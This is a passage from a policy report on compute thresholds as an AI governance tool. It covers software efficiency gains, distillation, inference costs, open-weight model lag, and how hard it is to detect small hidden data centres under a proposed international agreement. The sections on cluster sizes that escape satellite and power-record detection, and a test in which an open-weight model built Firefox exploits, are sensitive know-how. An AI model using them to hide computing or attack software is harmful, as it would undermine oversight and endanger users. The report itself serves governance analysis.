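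The estimates at both ends of the range have statistical problems. Ho's 2024 model assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time, and the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. At the high end, one of MIRI's trend lines implies a 30,000-fold fall each year. Epoch AI gives an example of how such numbers can arise. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and it performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. A likelier explanation for the difference is that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size.

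Two checks support the lower half of the range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the cost of running models and finds a gain of about threefold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Neither check directly measures catch-up in training, and running costs may fall at a different rate.

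Tenfold a year is the most reasonable single rate for estimating how long a threshold will hold. The threefold estimate leaves out distillation and most of post-training, so it is better as a slow case. The sixtyfold estimate is useful as a stress test, but even its author's overall guess was lower, at 20-fold.

### When the ability drops below the threshold

If the threshold is *T* FLOP, an ability that needs *F*₀ FLOP today drops to it after

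*t* = ln(*F*₀ / *T*) / ln *s*

years. The price of computing does not appear in this formula. The table applies it to the worked example, with the EU's threshold of 10^25. The last column assumes that computing also gets 23 per cent cheaper each year.

| Yearly fall in FLOP needed | Ability needs only 10^25 FLOP after | Ability costs $1 million after |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 20 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.9 years |
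| 10-fold | 1 year | 2.1 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.2 years |

Over 2.1 years, cheaper hardware alone would cut the cost of the ability from $192 million to $111 million, but the training run would still cross the EU's threshold. Software progress of threefold a year would, on its own, cut the cost to $19 million and bring the run down to the threshold. Together, they would cut the cost to $11 million. Cheaper hardware lets more developers afford the ability, but software progress also lets models that the threshold was meant to cover fall below it.

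Suppose a model needs about 10^26 training operations to gain a certain ability, which is also California's threshold. Once a developer can produce that ability with slightly fewer operations, the state's law no longer applies to the resulting model. A threshold ten times lower would keep covering such models for another 2.1 years if better software cuts the operations needed threefold a year, or for one more year if it cuts them tenfold.

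A fixed threshold can still keep covering the largest developers' newest models. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of, for Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. The growth is not perfectly steady. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

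The number of models above the thresholds is likely to rise. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Its median for models above 10^26 FLOP is 81. A regulator could have more models to supervise each year and still miss a growing share of the models with the ability that prompted the rule.

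Raising the threshold would exempt more capable models. Heim and Koessler note that lowering it in step with software progress would keep it tied to the same level of ability, but would extend the rules to start-ups and universities. They add that software progress sets only an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall, because a model with the same ability does less harm if society gets better at defending itself.

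They also criticise the EU for listing hardware efficiency among the reasons to update its threshold, because cheaper hardware does not change how dangerous a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is. A regulator that raises the threshold to reduce its workload accepts more risk.

Software progress creates a further problem for proposals that would use a threshold to ban training runs. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers an international agreement that prohibits large runs and puts all sizeable groups of AI chips under monitoring. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, governments have to lower the legal limit. They also have to look for ever smaller groups of chips, because someone could otherwise train the model on unmonitored hardware. Barnett thinks that governing compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were enough to train such a model.

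At 40 per cent of its peak speed, an RTX 5090 performs about 2.6×10^21 FLOP in a year. For one card to train a model in that time with an ability that initially required 10^26 FLOP, the compute needed would have to fall roughly 38,000-fold. That would take nearly ten years if the requirement fell threefold a year, and under five if it fell tenfold. It could easily take longer, because the card has only 32 gigabytes of memory and Gundlach and colleagues found much smaller software gains in small training runs. Ho and colleagues also say that their results are not compelling evidence that very small models can ever match much larger ones.

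### Hooker's criticism and the case for a first filter

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that they have a more basic problem than going out of date, because the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for any fixed number to track it.

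Part of the evidence is that small models now often beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39 to 77 per cent in two years. These comparisons are weaker evidence about compute than they look, because developers often train small models on much more data. A model with a twentieth of the parameters and five times the data takes a quarter of the compute to train.

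Hooker also points out that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. For example, xTrimoPGLM was trained with six times the American limit for biological models, which is 10^23 operations, but did not appear more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid that limit by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

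The count of training compute can be ambiguous. Some models consist of many "experts", only a few of which process each token, and a rule may not specify whether to count the training of all of them. Companies also combine several models into one product, and each model might be below the threshold even if their total training compute is above it.

One of Hooker's complaints is now outdated. In 2024 no model in use had reached the American threshold of 10^26 operations, so the rule seemed to cover only hypothetical systems. The largest training runs have now probably passed that level, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

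Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk, but each link is loose. They defend thresholds as a first filter. Crossing one should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. EU law already takes a similar approach to online platforms, requiring those with 45 million monthly users to assess risks.

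Compute works well as a threshold because developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. A cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. The threshold is also hard to evade by using less compute, because the same methods would then produce a weaker model. Other measures, such as test results, track risk more closely but come too late or cost too much to apply to every model. Hooker proposes replacing the fixed number with one that adjusts to each year's models, combined with an index of several risk measures.

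The filter argument is a good answer to the objection that thresholds catch harmless models, because later tests can clear them. It is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, which never reach the testing stage. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but the Commission has to know about the model first. Heim and Koessler expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would leave time for updates. That is plausible if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At tenfold or more, the requirement could drop from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP within a year, faster than most legislatures can amend a law.

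Regulators also have to trust the compute figures that developers report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to verify them. A developer just under the threshold may therefore face little scrutiny of its figures.

### Inference, fine-tuning and copying

A developer can make a finished model more capable by letting it do more computation on each question, for example by writing out long chains of reasoning or trying many answers and picking the best. This extra computation does not count as training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that it could make a model trained below a threshold as powerful as one trained above it.

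The effect can use up the whole margin in the worked example. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering, gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from roughly ten times the training compute. A reasoning model trained with 10^25 FLOP would then immediately match an older-style model trained with 10^26. If the gain were only fivefold, software progress of threefold a year would close the remaining factor of two in less than eight months.

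Performance often levels off as inference increases, and a model of GPT-4's generation probably could not make good use of 100,000 times the usual computation without much more research. Barnett adds that if dangerous results take a very large amount of inference, only large clusters could supply it, and governments may already be monitoring those. Counting inference toward the legal threshold would be awkward, because the same model would be above or below it depending on how someone used the model.

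Thresholds are also hard to apply to fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. For a model that took 10^26 FLOP to pre-train, that is 10^24 FLOP, or about $1.9 million at the price in the worked example. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model. If the law counts only the new operations, the adapted model is far below both thresholds. If it also counts the original run, every small company that adapts the model takes on the duties of a frontier developer.

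Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Someone who wants a recent frontier ability may therefore be able to download a model that has it before software progress makes such a model cheap to train.

Heim and Koessler recommend leaving fine-tuning out of the compute count, partly because it uses so little. That advice now fits the leading developers less well. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a smaller model and put more effort into the stages after pre-training. California's threshold includes those stages, and the EU's law mentions fine-tuning and synthetic data generation as part of the total.

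Copying from stronger models, or distillation, may be the hardest factor to estimate. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight reasoning model, came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks within months. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho estimates that R1's training took 4×10^24 FLOP and speculatively puts o1's at 4×10^25. If both estimates are right, R1 is below the EU's threshold and o1 is above it. Distillation may explain some of the difference in compute, but DeepSeek's own research also contributed.

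Ho concludes that distillation can probably cut the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, and the compute needed for a narrow task by much more. The next table shows the results when R1 was the teacher and smaller Qwen models were the students. AIME and MATH consist of mathematics problems, and GPQA of difficult science questions. Sizes are the number of parameters used for each token.

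| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of its teacher's score on MATH but less than half on the other two tests, so judging by MATH alone would greatly exaggerate how well copying works. Distilled models also tend to do worse on tasks that require much factual knowledge. A frontier company can make copying harder by keeping its best model private.

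Where copying does work, it costs very little. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on them once takes about 8×10^20 FLOP, or $1,500 at the price in the worked example, on top of the cost of the Qwen model it started from. Generating the tokens took even less computation. To bring such a student above a threshold, a law would have to count the teacher's training run as well, and it would then treat the 1.5-billion-parameter student almost the same as the 32-billion-parameter one.

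## Estimating the cost of running a capable model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model avoids the cost of training it and pays only for inference. One gaming card can run a model with 32 billion parameters, the size of one of the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The price of a given level of performance has also been falling several times faster than the price of computing. A person can therefore obtain an ability without doing any training to which a compute threshold could apply.

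### Memory, bandwidth, users and tokens

A chip has to hold the model in memory. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, 32 billion parameters take up 64 gigabytes, twice the memory of an RTX 5090. At 4 bits they take up 16 gigabytes, half the card's memory. Storing each parameter in fewer bits, which engineers call quantisation, usually reduces accuracy slightly.

The chip also needs room for a cache, a working record of every token in the conversation so far. Without it, the chip would have to process the whole text again for each new token. Epoch AI estimates total memory use by adding the parameters, the cache and about 2 gigabytes of overhead. It assumes 0.54 bytes per parameter for a typical 4-bit model, slightly more than the theoretical half byte. The table applies these figures to the 32-billion-parameter model.

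| Memory needed, in gigabytes | 8,000-token conversation | 20,000-token conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters at 4 bits | 17 | 17 |
| Cache | 7 | 16 |
| Overhead | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 26 | 35 |
| Memory on an RTX 5090 | 32 | 32 |

The model fits on the card with the shorter conversation but not with the longer one, which leaves room for a model of at most about 25 billion parameters. Some reasoning models already averaged 20,000 tokens per answer in 2025. Software can shrink the cache, so the limit is not firm.

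Memory bandwidth limits how fast the card can generate text. The card reads all 17 gigabytes of parameters to produce each token, which takes almost 10 milliseconds at 1.8 terabytes a second. One user can therefore get at most about 100 tokens a second. Some models run faster because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Qwen3 30B-A3B, for example, uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, but the card still has to hold all 30 billion in memory.

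The arithmetic for each token takes the card only about 0.3 milliseconds, so its processing units are idle most of the time. Data centres reduce this waste by batching, which means producing a token for many users each time the chips read the parameters. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites tests of Nvidia's Rubin racks by MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. With five requests at once, the system produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens a second, or 32 per user. Total output rose 61-fold, but users waited much longer for an answer to begin.

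A gaming card gains much less from batching because each conversation needs its own cache. Once the RTX 5090 has loaded the 32-billion-parameter model, it has room for fewer than two caches of 8,000 tokens.

Serving each user faster requires smaller batches, which raises the cost per token. SemiAnalysis tested H100s running DeepSeek's R1 and put the cost at $0.44 per million tokens when each user received 45 tokens a second, and $1.16 when each received 71.

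Running a model at home is not especially cheap per token. If the owner of an RTX 5090 runs it non-stop for three years at 100 tokens a second and pays ten cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, a million tokens cost about $0.37 at the card's launch price, or $0.86 at its November 2026 price. SemiAnalysis estimates that running R1, a much larger model, on Nvidia's GB300 costs $0.07 per million tokens. The home user pays more, but no cloud company can see the work or cut off access.

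The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens it takes. Epoch AI found that the average answer was getting 2.2 times as long each year for ordinary models and five times as long for reasoning models. If the price of a token halves in a year while answers become five times as long, each answer costs 2.5 times as much. Agents use even more tokens because they work through many steps and repeatedly refer to long files. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that this kind of work now dominates commercial inference.

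### How fast the price of a fixed ability falls

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given level of performance was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. *The Price of Progress*, published that November, found a fall of about 5- to 10-fold a year.

*The Price of Progress*, the later study, multiplied the number of tokens each model used to complete a test by the lowest price any provider charged. Epoch AI had compared prices per token, which makes a reasoning model look cheap even if it writes very long answers. The later study also included almost ten times as many models per test. Its data began in April 2024, so it missed any steep price falls in the market's first years.

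Its main estimates use only models that improved on earlier ones in score or price. Among these models, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (science questions) and 11.7-fold on AIME (mathematics). On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, it fell 4.7-fold, but that estimate uses only 13 data points, and its 90 per cent interval runs from a slight rise to a 32-fold fall. The price of a given score fell fastest near the frontier, by 31-fold a year among models with the highest GPQA scores, compared with 1.7-fold among those with the lowest.

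Newer data from Epoch AI point to a similar rate. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That price fell 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

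Roodman and Bye also found that the price of an ability falls more slowly as the ability gets older, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest that the first company to reach a level of performance can charge extra until competitors arrive. Forecasts that extend the first few months of price cuts will therefore probably make an ability look far cheaper than it will become.

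Two economic studies found much slower declines. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between models. It found that quality-adjusted prices fell about 70 per cent a year, or 3.3-fold. The fall came from new models, while older ones kept their prices. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that list prices fell about 40 per cent a year, or 1.7-fold, from January 2025 to July 2026, with no decline in the last seven months. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price of a completed task, but those data covered only 14 of the 87 models that matter most for Epoch AI's estimate.

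| Study | What it measures | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Price per token of the cheapest model with a given score | 9- to 900-fold |
| *The Price of Progress*, 2025 | Cost of completing a test, best-value models | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye, 2026 | Lowest cost of a given score on five tests | 13-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Marketplace prices adjusted for quality | 3.3-fold |
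| Zhu, 2026 | List prices per token adjusted for quality | 1.7-fold |

The estimates differ partly because some track the price of the cheapest model and others track prices across the whole market. If ten equally good models each cost $10 for a job and one is replaced by a model that costs $1, the lowest price falls by 90 per cent but the average falls by only 9 per cent. This difference in method doesn't explain the whole gap, because even the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell in price more slowly than those in the other studies.

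The lowest price is the better measure for a regulator worried about misuse, because someone who wants a particular ability can choose the cheapest model that has it. A reasonable estimate is that this price falls 5- to 13-fold a year for the first two years after an ability appears, and the lower end of that range is a safer estimate after that. Benchmarks may overstate the fall for practical work, which also involves failed attempts and checking results.

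### Competition, hardware and software

The price of using a model can fall because companies accept less profit, because chips improve or because models need less computation. *The Price of Progress* separates these causes by looking at open-weight models on their own. Any cloud company can offer such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. If the prices of all models fall faster than those of open-weight models, shrinking profits may explain the difference.

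The study then divides the open-weight trend by the improvement in hardware and counts the result as software progress. Its hardware figure comes from Rahman's 2024 estimate of a 30 per cent gain in performance per dollar (a factor of 1.30), but the study mistakenly uses this as a 30 per cent fall in price (a factor of 1.43). The next table uses 1.30.

| Yearly factor | Science questions | Mathematics |
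|---|---|---|
| Fall in price, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Fall in price, open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Share due to competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Share due to hardware | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Remainder, due to software | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The correction raises the estimate of software progress from about 3.2-fold to about 3.5-fold a year. This change is small compared with the uncertainty, as the study's 90 per cent intervals run from about 1.5 to 7 for science and about 1.4 to 8 for mathematics. The method also assumes that the cost of hosting a model follows the purchase price of chips, although changes in rents also affect most hosts.

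Price cuts that come from lower profit are easier to reverse than those that come from better software and hardware. An estimate of how cheap a model could become to run privately should use the open-weight rate of about 4.6-fold, because someone running a model privately pays no profit to its developer.

The price of a fixed ability fell, but running the newest models did not get cheaper. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of completing a benchmark stayed flat or rose over time. For some models, a single run of SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars. The newest models are often larger and reason for longer, which offsets the savings. The high cost of running them therefore doesn't mean that last year's abilities are still expensive.

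### What runs on one gaming card

In 2025, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on one top gaming card with the best models of any kind. It assumed 4-bit parameters and a conversation of 8,000 tokens, which allowed up to 28 billion parameters on an RTX 4090 and 40 billion on an RTX 5090. For each of four measures, it fitted a trend line to each group and calculated the average time between the two lines.

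| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two answers | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, scored 74 per cent on GPQA Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 per cent about seven months earlier.

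Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The LM Arena result is consistent with this, since users' own questions are harder to prepare for than a published test. But small models were improving faster on LM Arena, by 125 points a year compared with 80 for frontier models, so the gap was closing. The four results are not fully independent, because the Artificial Analysis index includes both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

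These data end in August 2025, and the lag may have changed since. Developers still release models of a suitable size. For instance, SemiAnalysis now tests Qwen 3.8 27B, which would fit on an RTX 5090 for conversations of moderate length. But Nvidia has not released a gaming card with more memory than the 5090, and agents need larger caches because their conversations are longer. Six to twelve months is a fair starting estimate of the lag for short tasks, but it is probably too short for long ones.

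Open-weight models of any size are closer to the frontier, with an average lag of four months. That is slightly longer than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a longer lag of six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills.

The largest open-weight models are too big for a gaming card but don't need a large cluster. Kimi K2.6's trillion parameters take up about 540 gigabytes at 4 bits. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory and rents for about $24 an hour at late-November prices. A small company, or a person with some savings, can afford that for a particular job.

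### Why a training threshold cannot reach a public model

A training threshold applies to whoever trains a model. Someone who downloads and runs the finished model does no training, so there are no training operations to count, however capable the model is. The original developer may have had to test the model before release, but that duty does not extend to the copies. The developer also cannot recall copies that thousands of people have saved, though it could switch off a model that it hosted itself.

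If a leading company releases a model with a new ability in January and the average lag holds, an open-weight model would match it in May, and anyone could run that model on a rented server. Based on the 2025 figures, a model that fits on a gaming card would match it between July and the next January. Training a model with the ability would still cost millions of dollars by then, even if software improved tenfold over the year.

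Public models can already do dangerous work. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model studied security patches that had not yet reached users, worked out which flaws they fixed, and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If costs fall at the open-weight rate of 4.6-fold a year, each attack would cost about $220 a year later.

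Thresholds can still affect what happens before release. If a developer has to test a model first, a government may learn about a dangerous ability while the developer can still withhold the parameters. The government loses that chance if the open-weight developer is outside the law's reach or used too little compute to cross the threshold, as DeepSeek may have done with R1. The lag then gives defenders some months to prepare, for example by fixing the flaws that the closed model can find.

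### Why scale still matters

Supporters of compute governance can reply that running one copy of a model is different from running it at scale. A gaming card can run a model that answers questions and writes short programs, but it cannot easily support an agent that works for days, or a million agents working at once.

Long tasks need a lot of memory. On Epoch AI's assumptions, the cache takes almost 0.9 gigabytes per thousand tokens. An agent with 128,000 tokens in context would need about 110 gigabytes for its cache alone, which exceeds the combined memory of three RTX 5090s. Newer models store the cache more compactly, but agents' tasks are also getting longer. Quilici and colleagues' benchmark for coding agents allows a million tokens.

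Running large numbers of agents takes a large cluster. In the MLCommons test, one Rubin system served 1,536 users at 32 tokens a second each. Serving a million agents at that speed would take about 650 systems. If each system uses all 72 of its chips, the 47,000 chips would draw almost 120 megawatts, including their share of the data centre's power overhead. An operation of that size would be as conspicuous as a large training run, but it could be much smaller with a cheaper model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents worldwide in the near future if they all run on cheap models.

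The reply is more convincing for some kinds of harm than for others. Large clusters matter if an attacker needs many agents, for example to attack thousands of companies at once or to speed up research, but they matter much less if one success is enough. The $1,000 that a Firefox attack cost would rent a server with eight H100s for about 42 hours, which is too small a job for any cluster limit aimed at frontier developers to cover.

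A rule about large-scale inference also needs a suitable measure of capacity. FLOP/s is a poor one because it counts only arithmetic. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, the measure mentioned earlier that also counts memory and communication between chips. The index expresses a chip's inference performance in GB300s, much as H100-equivalents express its arithmetic performance in H100s.

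In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales data and found that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year and 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If those rates continued, agent capacity would grow 21-fold in two years and computing capacity about 7-fold.

The gap between two chips can be much larger in output than in peak speed. At 8 bits, a GB300's peak speed is 2.3 times an H100's, and even its 4-bit peak is only about seven times the H100's 8-bit peak. But in SemiAnalysis' tests of R1, a GB300 produced 12 times as many tokens as an H100 when each user received 45 tokens a second, and 26 times as many at 71 tokens a second.

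Extra memory can also improve performance by more than its size suggests. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares the GB300 with the GB200, a chip from the same generation, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The GB300 costs 20 per cent more per hour to own and run, and based on its specifications, one would expect at most 25 per cent more performance per dollar. In the best case it delivered 131 per cent more, because its larger memory allowed the work to be divided among the chips more efficiently.

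A fixed FLOP/s limit on clusters would therefore become looser for inference. If each unit of computing power keeps getting 1.8 times as useful for agents each year, a cluster just below the limit could run about three times as many copies of the same model after two years.

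## Finding how small a cluster can still be detected

A limit on the size of computing clusters works only if governments can find the clusters that exceed it. They also need to find clusters to enforce a training threshold on developers who won't report their runs. The largest sites are easy to find, but as chips improve, the same computing power fits into a smaller site.

Using public methods, an observer can reliably recognise a data centre from outside only if it draws at least about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Observers recognise data centres by their power and cooling, so each generation of chips increases the computing power that can fit into a site just below this size.

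### Why hidden clusters are the weak point

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined whether governments could still enforce an international agreement on AI as the computing power needed to break it shrinks. They divide enforcement into three problems: stopping declared sites from doing forbidden work, keeping new chips away from undeclared sites, and finding existing undeclared sites. They conclude that finding undeclared sites becomes unmanageable first.

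Declared sites remain controllable at any size because inspectors know where the chips are. If monitoring leaves any doubt, they can cut the power to the whole building. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years with a serious effort. Their scheme involves installing special hardware in data centres, so it helps only with sites inspectors already know about.

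New chips are also fairly easy to control, because they come from a handful of factories. Governments could track each chip from the factory to its data centre or, in the worst case, halt production. Diverting enough chips gets easier as the number needed falls, but Koopmanschap and Barten see no cluster size at which tracking stops working. A secret factory would be larger and easier to find than the cluster it supplied.

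An undeclared site has no similar fallback, since nobody can inspect it or switch it off before finding it. A smaller site gives off weaker signals and resembles a larger number of ordinary buildings. It also employs fewer people who might report it. If each employee has a 2 per cent chance of reporting the site in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent with 100 employees and 10 per cent with five.

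### Sites of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 chips

The next table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's findings for sites of three sizes, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power).

| H100-equivalents | Power | Appearance from outside | Data centres worldwide that draw at least this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant beside a fairly small building | 335 to 1,325 |
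| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | No separate estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container, with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A 10-megawatt cluster can be detected by its cooling plant. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres, and just 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of big towers next to a small building is unusual. This method no longer works at 1 megawatt, and at 0.1 megawatts the outdoor equipment is a type found on 43 per cent of all American commercial buildings.

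Electricity records can also help reveal a data centre, because it draws nearly the same power day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the method works only if the power company shares its records. Combining methods helps if they fail for different reasons. If satellite images revealed 60 per cent of sites and power records independently revealed 50 per cent, using both would reveal 80 per cent.

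All of this assumes the owner is not trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although concealing one at the top of that range would be difficult.

### How firm the 10-megawatt figure is

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-source project, a program by Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite images. In its test, the program recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of these, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. A program that recognises half of all such sites would still miss all four one time in 16. The test also included no site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true cut-off could be anywhere in that range.

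Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this weakness and add that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public. The evidence shows that a 10-megawatt cluster can be detected, but it doesn't rule out detecting one of 5 megawatts.

Finding a data centre is also harder than recognising one in an image. Epoch AI searches permits, company documents and satellite images for large AI data centres, and the sites it has catalogued hold about 15 per cent of the world's AI chips. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch warns that some sites are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or existing databases, and that many data centres are smaller than 100 megawatts. A government with legal powers and more staff could do better. Even so, Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think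 that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres and may not always distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings.

### How much computing fits into 10 megawatts

Epoch AI gives two inconsistent rates of improvement in energy efficiency. It reports in its overview of AI chips that leading chips do roughly 40 per cent more computation per watt each year and that efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years. But growth of 40 per cent a year doubles efficiency in 2.1 years, and a doubling time of 2.7 years means growth of 29 per cent a year.

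The higher rate matches the two-year doubling time in Rahman (2024), *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. The 2.7-year doubling time probably comes from Epoch AI's 2023 study, which found that figure for general-purpose GPUs doing 32-bit arithmetic. For AI chips, the same study found 3.0 years, or 26 per cent a year. According to the overview, the B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as Nvidia's A100 of 2020, which works out to 32 per cent a year. A range of 29 to 40 per cent is therefore reasonable, and the next table applies it to a 10-megawatt site.

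| Years from the start | H100-equivalents at 29% a year | H100-equivalents at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 17,000 | 20,000 |
| 5 | 36,000 | 54,000 |
| 10 | 130,000 | 290,000 |

At 40 per cent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s need about 290 days for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. After five years, a site with the same power supply could do the run in 54 to 81 days.

The same rates show how long a fixed limit on cluster size could be enforced from outside. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents that draws 10 megawatts at the start would draw 1 megawatt, and need no more cooling than a hotel, after seven years at the higher rate or nine at the lower one.

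The table's starting figure is based on the H100, so it is already out of date for a site with the newest chips. A 10-megawatt site can hold 4,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, at about 2,500 watts each. Together they do as much 16-bit arithmetic as 16,000 H100s and as much 8-bit arithmetic as 35,000.

Computing power per watt can rise even faster at real sites that replace several generations of chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska holds 199,000 H100-equivalents and that its computing equipment uses 237 megawatts. Epoch projects that these figures will reach 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. Computing power would grow 4.5-fold and electricity use only 1.7-fold.

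These gains help a hidden site only if it can get new chips. If an agreement kept all new chips in declared sites, a hidden site would have only the chips it held when the agreement began. Its computing power would stop growing, although software progress would still let it train better models. Each year of delay in reaching such an agreement therefore adds more efficient chips to the stock that inspectors would have to find.

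### An agreement with a limit of 16 chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from MIRI, proposes a limit far below anything that satellites can detect. The agreement aims to stop anyone from building AI that is much smarter than humans at every mental task until it is safe to do so. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto decisions.

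The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP. It would also ban further training of existing models if that training used more than 10^23 FLOP. Within 120 days, every group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power or memory would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Chips in different buildings would count as one group if fast links connected them or if they worked on the same job.

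The limit of 16 H100s is a compromise. Few individuals own that many, which cost about $416,000 in 2025 at Epoch AI's price. Scher and colleagues put the cost at $500,000. The limit is also meant to make a forbidden training run impractically slow. At 16-bit precision and 40 per cent of peak speed, 16 H100s need five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues get two years by assuming 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent of peak speed. Two years is the safer figure for planning, since leading laboratories already train with 8-bit numbers and the draft would count each 8-bit operation in full.

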